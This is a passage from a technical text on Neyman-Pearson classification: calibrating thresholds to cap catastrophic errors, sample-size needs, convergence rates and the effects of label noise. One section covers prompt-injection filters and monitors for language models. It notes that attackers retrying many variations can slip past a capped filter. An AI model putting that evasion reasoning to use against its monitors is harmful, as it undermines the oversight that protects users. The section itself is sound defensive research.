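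The proof does not depend on the distribution of the scores or the quality of the model. A model that scored cases at random would still stay within the cap, but it would accept safe cases at no higher a rate than dangerous ones. However, the calibration cases must not influence the model. A model trained on them may give them unusually low scores, which would make the threshold too low.

If many cases have the same score, the algorithm is more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose the forager who judges mushrooms by color gives white ones a score of 1, mottled ones 2 and brown ones 3. Among 1,000 toxic mushrooms, about 900 are white and 80 mottled. With α = δ = 0.05, the threshold is then 2, so the forager accepts only brown mushrooms and has a type I error of 2%.

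### Why the observed error is a poor guide

For n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, the algorithm gives k = 962. Only 38 calibration cases score above the threshold, an observed type I error of 3.8%. Allowing an observed error of the full 5% would lower the threshold to the 950th score, but v(950) is about 54%, far above δ. That threshold is too low whenever 50 or fewer calibration cases score above q, which happens about half the time because the expected number is 50.

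That is why about half of the classifiers broke the cap in the simulation mentioned earlier. Tong and colleagues got the same result when they chose the threshold by five-fold cross-validation, which averages the observed error over five parts of the data. With the umbrella algorithm, at least 95% of the classifiers kept to the cap. In another simulation, they measured the error of each candidate threshold on a separate test set, and about 30% of the chosen classifiers still broke the cap.

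Most of these violations are small if the calibration sample is large. With 1,000 calibration cases, the simple method gives a true type I error between about 4.4% and 5.8% in two thirds of samples. With 100 cases, the range is about 3.6% to 8.3%.

A weaker guarantee limits only the average type I error over all possible calibration samples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of guarantee for monitors of large language models. To limit the average, the learner takes the lowest threshold at which (number of calibration cases above it + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. With 1,000 cases and a 5% cap, this is the 951st score, counting from the lowest. The average type I error is then just under 5%, but about 48% of calibration samples produce a classifier that exceeds the cap. A company that calibrates hundreds of filters may care mainly about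 the average, but the probability of exceeding the cap matters more for a single filter that will stay in use for years.

### How many dangerous cases a cap needs

The most cautious threshold the algorithm can choose is the highest calibration score. Its probability of breaking the cap is v(n) = (1 − α)ⁿ, so the algorithm needs

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ/ln(1 − α).

For δ = 0.05, this is roughly 3/α:

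| Cap α | Calibration cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

A stricter δ requires far fewer additional dangerous cases than a stricter α. At α = 5%, lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the minimum only from 59 cases to 135. The counting argument for conjunctions over ten attributes required about 280 dangerous cases for the same 5% cap, because it had to cover all 59,049 conjunctions at once. Fewer are needed here because the model is already fixed and only the threshold remains to be chosen.

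With the minimum number of cases, the threshold is usually much higher than necessary. The next table shows typical results for the running example with α = δ = 0.05.

| Calibration cases | k | Typical threshold | Safe cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 59 | 2.27 | 61% |
| 100 | 99 | 2.13 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 962 | 1.77 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 9,537 | 1.68 | 37% |
| Curves known | – | 1.645 | 36% |

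With 1,000 calibration cases, not knowing the curves therefore costs about 5 of every 100 safe cases.

A lower cap on the catastrophic error rate requires a larger set of already recorded dangerous cases. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous and the learner can only sample at random, it must label about 3 million cases to find the 2,995 dangerous ones needed for a cap of 0.1%. For a cap of one in a million, it must label about 3 billion. Training the model takes additional dangerous cases.

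Some catastrophes are too rare for even a loose cap. Tong and colleagues used data from the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities worldwide. Of 6,365 observations, only 60 came before the start of a mass killing by a state. Setting aside half of those for calibration gives 30, too few to support a cap below 7.4% even with δ = 0.1. To help users choose a cap, they calculate the lowest α that each k can guarantee and plot it against the share of safe cases accepted. In their plot, a type II error of at most 40% corresponded to a cap of around 20%, which would mean missing up to one mass killing in five. Each guarantee in such a plot applies to a k chosen in advance, so a user who picks the most attractive point after seeing the plot can no longer rely on δ.

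No sample is large enough to certify a type I error of zero, because (1 − α)ⁿ is 1 for every n when α = 0. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its thresholds for harmful text at the score of the least harmful-looking of 100 known harmful examples, so that the filter misses none of them. If those examples are a fresh random sample of harmful text, this result supports a cap of about 3% on the miss rate at δ = 0.05, because a filter that misses 3% of harmful texts would still catch all 100 about one time in twenty.

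### Fitting a curve to the scores

A learner with fewer than 59 dangerous cases can still set a threshold for a 5% cap if it assumes a shape for the distribution of scores. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the measurements in each class follow a normal distribution, with different means but the same variances and correlations. If the score is a weighted sum of the measurements, the scores of dangerous cases are then normal too. For α = 0.05, the ideal threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above their mean.

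The learner has to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation, and using the plain estimates would again put the threshold too low about half the time. The method therefore uses an upper confidence limit for the mean and an upper bound for the standard deviation, neither of which requires a minimum of 59 cases. The motivating example is a set of 181 lung cancer patients, of whom only 31 had mesothelioma. If mesothelioma is the dangerous class, the umbrella algorithm can't guarantee a 5% cap at δ = 0.05 even if it uses all 31 for calibration.

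One study compared the umbrella algorithm and the parametric method on gene measurements from 118 breast cancer patients, 75 of them in the class treated as dangerous, with δ = 0.1. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the umbrella algorithm had too few cases for any cap of 8% or less. The parametric method broke a 5% cap in 2.1% of splits, with a type II error of 66%. At a 10% cap, the parametric method broke the cap in 1.5% of splits and had a type II error of 52%, while the umbrella algorithm broke it in 11.1% of splits and had a type II error of 45%. These violation rates are imprecise because the test sets were small.

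The parametric bounds can be very loose when the score depends on many measurements. In a simulation with 2,000 measurements, the parametric threshold led to a type II error of 82%, compared with 25% for the umbrella algorithm with the same scoring method. Tong, Xia and colleagues recommend the umbrella algorithm whenever there are enough dangerous cases and the score uses more than a few measurements.

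More seriously, the cap depends on the assumed curve being right where there are almost no data. Suppose the learner in the running example assumes that dangerous cases have scores from N(0,1). This is true of 99% of them, but the other 1% look just like safe cases and have scores from N(2,1). A threshold of 3.09, meant to cap the type I error at 0.1%, then gives an error rate of 0.24%. A threshold of 4.753, meant to let through one in a million, lets through about 30. A sample of 30 dangerous cases has a 74% chance of containing none of these lookalikes, so the learner would usually see no sign of the problem.

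When dangerous cases are scarce, how they are split between training and calibration also matters. Tong, Xia and colleagues try shares from 10% to 90% and keep the one with the lowest cross-validated type II error. In their simulations, this did better than an even split. They acknowledge that choosing a new share for every data set loses the guarantee. The guarantee holds if the learner chooses the share on one data set and applies it to others.

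### Screening molecules

In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the umbrella algorithm to tensors, which are multidimensional arrays of numbers. They turned each molecule's structure into a tensor, trained a neural network to score the tensors, and set the threshold using held-out cases of the more important class. In the MUTAG data, that class is compounds that strongly promote mutations. In the COX2 and BZR data, it is biologically active compounds, and the more serious error is overlooking a possible drug.

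The table compares the network's usual threshold with the calibrated one over 100 random splits.

| Data | Cap α | Permitted δ | Splits that broke the cap, usual / calibrated | Type II error, usual / calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 3% | 40% | 86% / 40% | 19% / 85% |
| COX2 | 1% | 30% | 67% / 26% | 78% / 96% |
| BZR | 1% | 30% | 80% / 33% | 55% / 84% |

Calibration made violations much rarer, but these values of δ are far too high for a catastrophic error, and the data sets are too small for anything much stricter. At α = 1% and δ = 5%, the algorithm needs 299 calibration cases. COX2 has only 365 compounds in the important class, and about 182 of them were available for calibration. With that many cases, a threshold set at the highest score exceeds the cap with probability 16%, and one set at the second highest exceeds it with probability 46%. Raising δ from 30% to 40% therefore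 doesn't change the threshold. Even with these loose guarantees, the calibrated classifiers reject most of the compounds they should accept.

### Filters for language models

Xia and colleagues used the umbrella algorithm for the Weibo posts about strikes. Recent work applies similar calibration to filters that screen the inputs and outputs of language models. One threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Letting an attack through is the catastrophic error, and blocking harmless text is the tolerable one.

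Many commercial language models that serve as filters answer only "block" or "allow", so there is no score to set a threshold on. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, instead choose among prompts, the instructions that tell the filter how to judge a text. Their first method generates 20 prompts from training data and counts how many held-out attacks each one misses. It then uses the binomial distribution to turn each count into an upper confidence limit on the miss rate. Among the prompts whose limit is at most α, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless texts.

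Each of the 20 limits could be wrong, so the method allows each a failure probability of only δ/20. The umbrella algorithm doesn't need this correction because its candidate thresholds, unlike prompts, lie in order along a single scale, and the cap fails only if the chosen threshold is below q. With α = δ = 0.1, certifying a single prompt takes at least 22 attacks, and certifying one of 20 takes at least 51.

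The second method rewrites prompts using the results of earlier ones. This would normally invalidate the confidence limits, because the held-out attacks would influence which prompts the method tests. The method therefore reveals only coarse information about the held-out results and makes the limits stricter as the search goes on.

The next table shows the second method's results on new test data when GPT-5.4 mini screened documents for hidden instructions, with δ = 0.1.

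| Prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless texts let through |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no cap | 38% | 93% |
| Cap of 30% | 18% | 89% |
| Cap of 20% | 14% | 85% |
| Cap of 10% | 1% | 78% |

Across two filter models, two prompt-injection data sets and three caps, every certified prompt stayed within its cap on the test data. The first method certified a prompt in eight of the twelve settings, and the second did so in all twelve. Jawad and colleagues also screened language model outputs for private information. With a 30% cap, the first method's prompt missed 15% of violations and let through 97% of harmless answers, while the original prompt missed 52% of violations and let through every harmless answer.

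Monitors that produce a score can use a threshold directly. Schirmer and colleagues study monitors that score an answer repeatedly while a language model is writing it, and raise an alarm as soon as the score falls below the threshold. Because an answer's lowest score determines whether it triggers an alarm, they calibrate the threshold on that score. They tested a cap on missed errors only for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The miss rate stayed within the cap, but strict caps caused many false alarms. In experiments with toxic and malicious content, they capped only the false alarms.

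A cap on the miss rate applies to one attempt per attack, but an attacker can try many variations. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time. Jawad and colleagues tested this with up to 100 attempts per attack, using GPT-4o mini as the filter. The prompt their second method chose for a 10% cap let through at most 7% of attacks, while two prompts optimized without a cap let through about 80%. They stress that their guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts.

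Caps of 10% to 30% are also very loose for an irreparable error. With 20 candidate prompts and δ = 0.1, the first method would need at least 5,296 held-out attacks to certify a cap of 0.1%, and the chosen prompt would have to block all of them.

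## How low the tolerable error can go under a cap

A calibrated threshold caps the type I error of any model, but with a poor model the classifier may reject nearly every safe case. To limit the tolerable error too, the learner has to account for the cap when choosing the classifier. The benchmark is the hypothesis with the lowest type II error among those in the class whose true type I error is at most α. The learner's excess type II error is its type II error minus the benchmark's.

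### Searching a class under a limit

The most direct method is constrained empirical risk minimization, which Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel analyzed in 2002. The learner picks the hypothesis with the lowest observed type II error among those whose observed type I error is at most α + ε₀/2, where ε₀/2 is the slack. The analysis relies on uniform convergence, which means that the observed error rates of all hypotheses in the class are close to the true ones at the same time. *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) builds on this analysis.

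Suppose every observed type I error is within ε₀/2 of the true one, and every observed type II error is within ε₁/2. The chosen hypothesis then has a true type I error of at most α + ε₀. The benchmark's observed type I error is at most α + ε₀/2, so it was also a candidate, and the chosen hypothesis has an observed type II error no higher than the benchmark's. Its true type II error therefore exceeds the benchmark's by at most ε₁.

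For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of

ε₀ = √(2(ln |H| + ln(2/δ₀))/n₀) and ε₁ = √(2(ln |H| + ln(2/δ₁))/n₁),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of dangerous and safe examples, and δ₀ and δ₁ are the permitted probabilities that each margin fails. The dangerous examples therefore limit how far the type I error can exceed the cap, and the safe examples limit the excess type II error. With 1,000 hypotheses, 1,000 dangerous examples, a million safe ones and δ₀ = δ₁ = 0.05, ε₁ is about half a percentage point but ε₀ is about 15 points. A learner that aims for 5% is then guaranteed only a type I error below 20%, and more safe examples won't improve that.

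For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces ln |H|, but the constants are large. Scott and Nowak consider a class of rules with d = 1 and margins of 20 percentage points, each with a 10% chance of failure. Their bound requires 97,104 examples, half from each class, while Cannon and colleagues' earlier bound for random samples requires 2.9 million. Rounding the rules to leave only 65,536 of them reduces the requirement to 1,409.

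### What the slack permits

The slack lets the true type I error slightly exceed α, and in practice it usually does. Accepting more cases lowers the type II error, so the learner tends to use all the slack. In the running example, suppose α is 5% and the learner allows an observed type I error of up to 6%. With 1,000 dangerous examples, the true type I error exceeds 5% in about 93% of samples. With 10,000, it does so almost every time, because the observed rate is then a more accurate estimate of the true rate, which is near 6%. Violations shrink with more data only if the slack shrinks too, as it does in Scott and Nowak's formula.

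In *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Tong (2013) objects that a good classifier should respect the level the user chose, not a relaxed version of it. One remedy is to set α below the level the user wants. Scott and Nowak show that the type I error, averaged over training samples, is at most α + ε₀ + δ₀. With 256 hypotheses and 1,000 dangerous examples, the smallest possible value of ε₀ + δ₀ is 15.7 percentage points, so a user who wants an average of at most 20% would set α to 4.3%.

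The learner can make the cap itself hold with probability 1 − δ₀ by replacing the slack with a safety margin and considering only hypotheses whose observed type I error is at most α − ε₀/2. Uniform convergence then keeps their true type I errors within α. With 1,000 hypotheses and α = δ₀ = 0.05, this requires at least 2,120 dangerous examples. With fewer, the limit on observed error is negative, so even the rule that rejects everything exceeds it.

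### When a strict cap makes the tolerable error jump

The safety margin may rule out the benchmark. The learner is then guaranteed only to match the best hypothesis with a true type I error of at most α − ε₀, which may reject many more safe cases than the benchmark does. The difference is modest in the running example, where tightening the cap from 5% to 4% raises the lowest possible type II error from 36% to 40%. This increase disappears as the margin shrinks.

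If the forager who judges mushrooms by color accepts both brown and mottled ones, the type I error is exactly 10% and the type II error is 20%. Under a cap of 10%, any safety margin rules this out. The forager can then accept only brown mushrooms, which raises the type II error to 50%, however many mushrooms the training sample contains. If the type I error of accepting both colors were 9.9% instead, enough data would eventually allow the forager to accept both. But by the formula for ε₀, this would take about 11.5 million toxic examples with eight possible color rules and δ₀ = 0.05.

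The jump occurs because no color rule has a type I error just below the cap. It can also occur with a continuous range of rules if few dangerous cases lie near the boundary. Suppose 95% of dangerous cases have scores between 0 and 1, the other 5% are spread evenly between 2 and 3, and safe cases are spread evenly between 1 and 3. With a cap of 5%, a threshold of 1 rejects no safe cases. Every threshold from 1 to 2 has a type I error of exactly 5%, so with a cap of 4.9% the threshold has to rise to 2.02, which rejects 51% of safe cases.

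Cannon and colleagues had suspected that a learner with a strict cap can't control its excess type II error in every population, and Rigollet and Tong proved it with a small example. Scores in both classes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One base classifier rejects everything, and the other accepts only scores up to α. Every weighted average of the two makes the same decisions as one or the other. To keep its type I error strictly below α, the learner has to reject everything, so its type II error is 100% instead of 1 − α. For α = 5%, the increase is only five percentage points, but more data doesn't reduce it.

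Randomization would remove the jump in the color example. If the forager needed to keep the type I error down to 9%, accepting each mottled mushroom with probability 7/8 would raise the type II error only from 20% to 23.75%. In the example with scores, a richer class would help because it could include a rule that accepts all scores between 1 and 2, where there are no dangerous cases, and 98% of those between 2 and 3.

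### Why convex losses avoid the jump

Rigollet and Tong require two things of a classifier. With high probability its type I error must be at most α, and its excess type II error must shrink to zero at a known rate as the samples grow. Results that establish both are now called Neyman–Pearson oracle inequalities, after the imaginary oracle that knows the distributions and so can find the best rule.

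They achieve a version of this by replacing both errors with convex surrogate losses. The learner takes a weighted average of the scores from M base classifiers, such as small decision trees. It chooses the weights that minimize the average surrogate loss on safe examples while keeping the average loss on dangerous ones at or below α − κ/√n₀, where κ grows only as √ln(M/δ). Standard algorithms can solve this convex problem.

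Convexity limits how much the safety margin raises the loss on safe cases. Suppose some weighted average of the classifiers, the cautious one, has a surrogate type I loss of α − ν₀, and the learner must tighten its cap from α to α − ν, where ν is smaller than ν₀. It can mix the scores of the best classifier under the original cap with those of the cautious one, giving the cautious one a weight of ν/ν₀. By convexity, the mixture's loss on dangerous cases is at most α − ν. Its loss on safe cases exceeds the best classifier's by at most ν/ν₀ times the largest possible loss, which shrinks to zero as ν does. Mixing scores doesn't average the actual error rates in this way, which is why the true type II error jumps in Rigollet and Tong's example.

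With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the surrogate type I loss, and therefore the true type I error, is at most α. The surrogate type II loss exceeds the lowest value possible under the cap by at most a multiple of κ/(α√n₀) + κ/√n₁. The number of dangerous examples, n₀, now limits both errors because it determines how large the safety margin must be. It matters more as the cap gets stricter, because √n₀ is multiplied by α in the first term's denominator.

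The constants are too large for these bounds to be useful in practice. With the hinge loss, 100 base classifiers including one that rejects everything, and α = δ = 0.05, the limit on the observed loss becomes positive only at about 106,000 dangerous examples. The bound on the type II loss starts to apply at 1.7 million, where it still allows an excess of 2, the largest possible hinge loss.

The second requirement also holds only for the surrogate loss. As in the running example, a 5% cap on the hinge loss keeps the true type I error well below 5%, so the classifier rejects more safe cases than it has to. More data doesn't close that gap. Rigollet and Tong regard some extra rejections as unavoidable for a conservative learner.

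### How fast the excess can shrink

A learner that knows the distribution of dangerous cases needs no safety margin, because it can calculate every hypothesis's type I error exactly. It has to estimate only the type II errors, from n safe examples. In *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Kalan and Kpotufe (2024) determined how fast the excess type II error can then shrink in the worst case, for any class of finite VC dimension and any α below 1/2.

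How low the tolerable error can go depends on whether the class separates three points, meaning that it contains two hypotheses that both reject one case and each accept exactly one of two other cases, but not the same one. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess is on the order of √(d/n) for some distribution of dangerous cases if the class separates three points, and on the order of d/n or zero otherwise.

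| Class | VC dimension | Separates three points | Worst-case excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept scores at or above a threshold | 1 | No | 1/n or 0 |
| Accept one single case | 1 | Yes | 1/√n |
| Accept scores on either chosen side of a threshold | 2 | Yes | 1/√n |
| Any class with d ≥ 3 | d | Yes | √(d/n) |

The slower rate arises when the learner has to compare two groups of safe cases. Suppose two kinds of mushroom each account for 4% of the toxic ones, and the cap is 5%. A forager can accept either kind but not both, and should accept the kind that accounts for more of the edible ones. Distinguishing a 30% share from a 32% share takes several thousand edible examples, and distinguishing 30% from 31% takes about four times as many. In Kalan and Kpotufe's general proof, the learner faces about d/2 such choices at once.

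If a class doesn't separate three points, the learner never has to make such comparisons. Any two hypotheses within the cap each accept less than half of the dangerous cases, so there is some case that both reject. One of them must then accept everything the other accepts, or the class would separate three points. So the hypotheses within the cap are nested, and accepting more cases can only lower the type II error. In the running example, the learner can set the threshold at 1.645 without seeing any safe examples.

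The rate of 1/n applies when there is no largest hypothesis within the cap. Suppose half of all dangerous cases have a score of exactly 2, and few score higher. Every threshold above 2 meets the cap, but a threshold of 2 doesn't, and the safe cases may be concentrated just above 2. The learner can place its threshold between 2 and the lowest safe example above 2. It then misses a new safe case only if that case scores lower than all n safe examples above 2, which in the worst case happens with probability 1/(n + 1). If scores are whole numbers, there is always a lowest threshold within the cap, and the excess is zero.

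Ordinary classification has no such easy classes, because for any class with at least two hypotheses, the worst-case excess error shrinks no faster than 1/√n. Even with thresholds, an ordinary learner has to judge whether safe or dangerous cases are more common between two possible cut-offs. Faster rates require a favorable population, such as one with little label noise.

Kalan and Kpotufe find the same division between classes when the learner has only a sample of dangerous cases and may exceed the cap α by up to ε₀. Staying within that limit requires on the order of (d + log(1/δ₀))/ε₀² dangerous examples, up to logarithmic factors. The slack doesn't make the hard classes easier in the worst case, because in some populations no hypothesis has a type I error between α and α + ε₀.

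### Competing with the best rule of all

A small excess is of little use if every hypothesis in the class is poor. The Neyman–Pearson lemma describes the best possible rule, and a learner can approach that rule by searching larger classes as its data grow. Scott and Nowak's method finds the best candidate in each of a series of classes. It then adds a penalty for the size of the class to each candidate's observed type II error and picks the candidate with the lowest total. If the classes grow suitably, then in every population the type I error converges to α and the type II error converges to the lowest possible under the cap.

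This convergence can be arbitrarily slow without assumptions about the population. Scott and Nowak study decision trees in which each split halves the range of one of k measurements. If the best rule has a fairly smooth boundary and the safe cases aren't too concentrated, both errors approach their targets at a rate of n^(−1/(k+1)). Halving the bound takes 8 times as much data for two measurements and 2,048 times as much for ten.

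Tong instead estimates the densities of safe and dangerous cases, divides one by the other and sets a threshold on the estimated ratio. This was the first method shown to satisfy both requirements for the actual error rates. It assumes that the densities are smooth and that few dangerous cases have likelihood ratios close to the best threshold, since small errors in the estimated ratio can put those cases on the wrong side. But there must be enough dangerous cases near the threshold to locate it from the sample, because if there are almost none, a wide range of thresholds gives nearly the same type I error.

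Tong, Xia and colleagues proved the first such result for a parametric model, the same normal model they use for their parametric threshold. They fit a linear score that uses only some of the measurements, then use the umbrella algorithm to set its threshold on held-out dangerous cases, which guarantees the cap. The other dangerous cases and all the safe ones determine how good the score is, and so how low the type II error can go. If the measurements aren't normal, the cap still holds, but the excess type II error may no longer shrink to zero.

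## How wrong labels weaken each guarantee

Every guarantee so far measures errors against the recorded labels. If an expert records a toxic mushroom as edible, a learner that accepts it is counted as correct. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, cite estimates that about 5% of labels in real-world databases are wrong. The harm depends mainly on which class the wrong labels come from and whether they are concentrated in particular kinds of cases.

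The simplest model is class-conditional label noise, in which labelers record each dangerous case as safe with probability ρ and each safe case as dangerous with probability η, regardless of the case's other features. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that theorists typically require ρ + η < 1. If ρ = 0.3 and η = 0.7, for example, labelers record 30% of each class as safe, so the labels contain no information. One of the two rates is zero under one-sided noise. Under case-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label also varies with the features, for example because experts make more mistakes on mushrooms that resemble the other class.

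### One wrong label can break the zero-error promise

The closure algorithm accepts every example recorded as safe, and usually many other cases. In the earlier conjunction example, the safe examples 11010 and 10011 led to a rule that requires attributes 1 and 4, forbids attribute 3 and accepts four cases. If this is the true rule and an expert records the dangerous case 00110 as safe, the three examples have only attribute 4 in common. The closure then accepts 16 cases, 12 of them dangerous.

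If 0.1% of the examples recorded as safe are really dangerous, 1,000 such labels are all correct with probability 37%, and 10,000 with probability below 0.01%. More data therefore makes the guarantee less likely to hold. The 351 examples that were enough for rectangles with ε = δ = 0.05 are all correct only 70% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require fewer than about one wrong label in 6,800. If two experts check every label and each independently misses 0.1% of the errors that matter, only about one label in a million is wrong, and 10,000 labels are all correct with probability 99%. But the gain is much smaller if the same species confuses both experts.

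Safe cases recorded as dangerous don't harm the closure algorithm, which doesn't use dangerous examples. They can harm perfect selective classification, which uses both classes. In an earlier example, exactly one of 1,000 rare kinds of mushroom is toxic. If an expert records an edible specimen of a rare kind as toxic, and no other example contradicts that label, the version space contains only the hypothesis that this kind is the toxic one. The learner then accepts every other kind, including the one that really is toxic.

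Sometimes a wrong label can be detected because no hypothesis fits the data. Suppose cases scoring below 1.2 are dangerous, and the highest-scoring example labeled "dangerous" scores 0.9. If a dangerous case scoring 0.5 is labeled "safe", no threshold fits both examples. If the mislabeled case scores 1.1 instead, a threshold still fits, and the learner accepts everything above 1.1, including dangerous cases that score below 1.2.

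### Minimizing disagreements

A learner can tolerate wrong labels if it picks the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest of them, but it then gives up the promise of zero errors. Angluin and Laird introduced this approach for labels that are wrong at random. Under class-conditional noise, a hypothesis with joint error rates FP and FN disagrees with an expected share of labels equal to

(1 − 2ρ)FP + (1 − 2η)FN + a constant.

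If the two noise rates are equal and below 1/2, the noise shrinks both terms by the same factor, so the most accurate hypothesis still has the fewest expected disagreements. Unequal rates weight the two kinds of error differently. With ρ = 0.4 and η = 0, a false positive counts only a fifth as much as a false negative, and if ρ exceeds 1/2, false positives reduce the number of disagreements. The relabeling method for reliable learning uses this effect by setting η to 1/2 − ε/4. The low-error strategy for abstention also ranks hypotheses by their observed errors, so accidental noise also changes how it weights the two errors.

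Noise in both directions increases the number of examples needed. Caro (2020) proves in *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels* that on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/(ε(1 − 2η)²) examples are enough if the class contains the true rule and the noise rate is at most η in both directions. At 40% noise, this bound is 25 times as large as without noise. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that minimizing disagreements achieves the same bound up to logarithmic factors.

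One-sided noise weakens the guarantee much less. If labelers sometimes record dangerous cases as safe but never the reverse, every case recorded as dangerous is dangerous. The minimum one-sided disagreement rule considers only hypotheses that reject all of these cases and picks the one that rejects the fewest examples recorded as safe. Simon's *PAC-Learning in the Presence of One-sided Classification Noise* proves upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed, and this rule comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

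For a finite class, a version of the earlier counting argument shows that (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/(ε(1 − √ρ)) examples are enough. For conjunctions over ten attributes with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, one-sided noise of 40% raises the number from about 1,400 to about 3,800. A similar calculation gives about 69,000 for 40% noise in both directions.

Finding the hypothesis that the rule selects is often NP-hard, but Simon gives fast algorithms for some simple classes, including rectangles and unions of intervals. Blum and Kalai, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, point out that every class learnable under random two-sided noise is also learnable under one-sided noise. Parity functions, which accept a case if an odd number of listed attributes are present, are also learnable under one-sided noise. According to Diochnos, experts widely believe that learning them under two-sided noise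 is computationally hard, and several cryptographic systems depend on that.

### Reliable learning tolerates only one kind of wrong label

A reliable learner limits recorded false positives, which are accepted cases with the label "dangerous", to a share ε of all cases. Suppose labelers record a share ρ of dangerous cases as safe and make no other mistakes. Of the dangerous cases that the classifier accepts, a share 1 − ρ still have the correct label, so (1 − ρ)FP ≤ ε, and therefore

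FP ≤ ε/(1 − ρ).

With ε = 1% and ρ = 10%, the true joint false positive rate is at most 1.1%. The benchmark stays the same, because any hypothesis that accepts some dangerous cases still has recorded false positives. The margin for false negatives also grows to ε/(1 − ρ), because accepting a dangerous case that labelers recorded as safe counts as correct.

The bound also holds when the noise depends on the case, if ρ is the highest probability that labelers will record any kind of dangerous case as safe. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* describes reliable learning as allowing an adversary to corrupt the labels of negative cases arbitrarily. The learner can still match the benchmark, but only when errors are counted against the recorded labels. If labelers always record one toxic species as edible, ρ is 1, and a learner that accepts every specimen of that species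 appears to make no mistakes on it.

Labeling safe cases as dangerous can make the guarantee empty. If labelers do this to any fixed share η of safe cases, every hypothesis that accepts safe cases has recorded false positives, so the benchmark becomes the rule that rejects everything.

A learner that counts each false positive as much as 2/ε false negatives can tolerate a few false positives. Suppose a group of cases is entirely safe, but labelers record a fraction η of them as dangerous. Accepting each case then has an average loss of η, and rejecting it has an average loss of (ε/2)(1 − η). With ε = 0.01, accepting is better only if η is below about 0.5%. Above that rate, the learner rejects everything.

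### Random errors make a capped threshold too strict

The umbrella algorithm sets its threshold using cases labeled "dangerous". If labelers miss some dangerous cases at random, the rest are still a random sample of all dangerous cases, so the cap holds, though the calibration sample is smaller. Safe cases labeled "dangerous" cause the problem, because they tend to have high scores and push the threshold up.

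Yao and colleagues illustrate this with the scores from the running example. Suppose 15% of the cases recorded as dangerous are really safe. The threshold that 5% of the recorded dangerous cases exceed then rises from 1.645 to 2.52. As a result, the true type I error falls from 5% to about 0.6%, and the type II error rises from 36% to 70%.

When dangerous cases are rare, even very accurate labelers can produce this effect. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous and labelers record 0.1% of safe cases as dangerous, about half of the cases recorded as dangerous are safe. With a 5% cap, the threshold is then about 3.28, and the classifier rejects 90% of safe cases.

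Under class-conditional noise, the threshold errs on the cautious side as long as the classifier accepts safe cases at a higher rate than dangerous ones. Even if the score ranked cases backwards, the true type I error couldn't exceed the cap by much. If 85% of the cases labeled dangerous really are dangerous, and the classifier accepts at most 5% of the cases with that label, its true type I error is at most 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%.

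### Correcting the threshold

Yao and colleagues remove the excess caution by estimating how far the recorded type I error overstates the true one. Let u be the share of recorded dangerous cases that are really safe, and v the share of recorded safe cases that are really dangerous. Let A₀ and A₁ be the shares of recorded dangerous and recorded safe cases that the classifier accepts. Both recorded groups are mixtures of the same two classes, which leads to

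true type I error = A₀ − (u/(1 − u − v)) × (A₁ − A₀).

In the example, u = v = 0.15, so the multiplier is 0.214. A threshold of 1.645 accepts 13.8% of the recorded dangerous cases and 55.0% of the recorded safe ones, a difference of 41.2 percentage points. The correction is 0.214 × 41.2, or 8.8 points, and subtracting it from 13.8% gives the true type I error of 5%.

The noise-adjusted umbrella algorithm splits the recorded dangerous cases into three parts, one to train the model, one to supply possible thresholds and one to estimate A₀. It splits the recorded safe cases into two parts, one for training and one for estimating A₁. For each possible threshold, it calculates an upper confidence limit on the recorded type I error and subtracts the estimated correction. It then picks the lowest threshold for which the result is at most α. Yao and colleagues prove that the probability of the true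 type I error exceeding α is at most δ plus terms that vanish as the samples grow.

In one simulation with u = v = 0.1, α = δ = 0.05 and 2,000 recorded cases of each class, the adjusted algorithm exceeded the cap in 4.6% of runs, and its type II error averaged 37%. The original algorithm never exceeded the cap, but its type II error was 65%. The adjustment also helped on a set of 4,601 emails, where the more serious error was treating a legitimate message as spam. Yao and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the labels and tested four learning methods with α = δ = 0.1. The adjusted versions exceeded the cap in 8.0% to 9.6% of runs. With random forests, the adjustment reduced the type II error from 15.2% to 12.0%.

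General methods for learning from noisy labels don't take a cap as an input, so they don't replace this adjustment. In another simulation with a 10% cap, one such method exceeded the cap in 62% to 71% of runs.

### Why the correction needs a lower limit on the noise

The correction lowers the threshold, so overestimating the noise lowers it too far and may break the cap, while underestimating the noise only causes more safe cases to be rejected than necessary. Yao and colleagues therefore require values for u and v that are no higher than the true ones. The next table shows the results when both true values were 5% and α = δ = 0.1.

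| Assumed values of u and v | Runs that broke the cap, 200 cases per class | Runs that broke the cap, 2,000 per class | Type II error, 2,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 13.6% | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| No correction | 0.3% | 0% | 26.8% |

Overestimating the noise does more harm as the sample grows, because the algorithm leaves a smaller safety margin while the error in the assumed noise stays the same.

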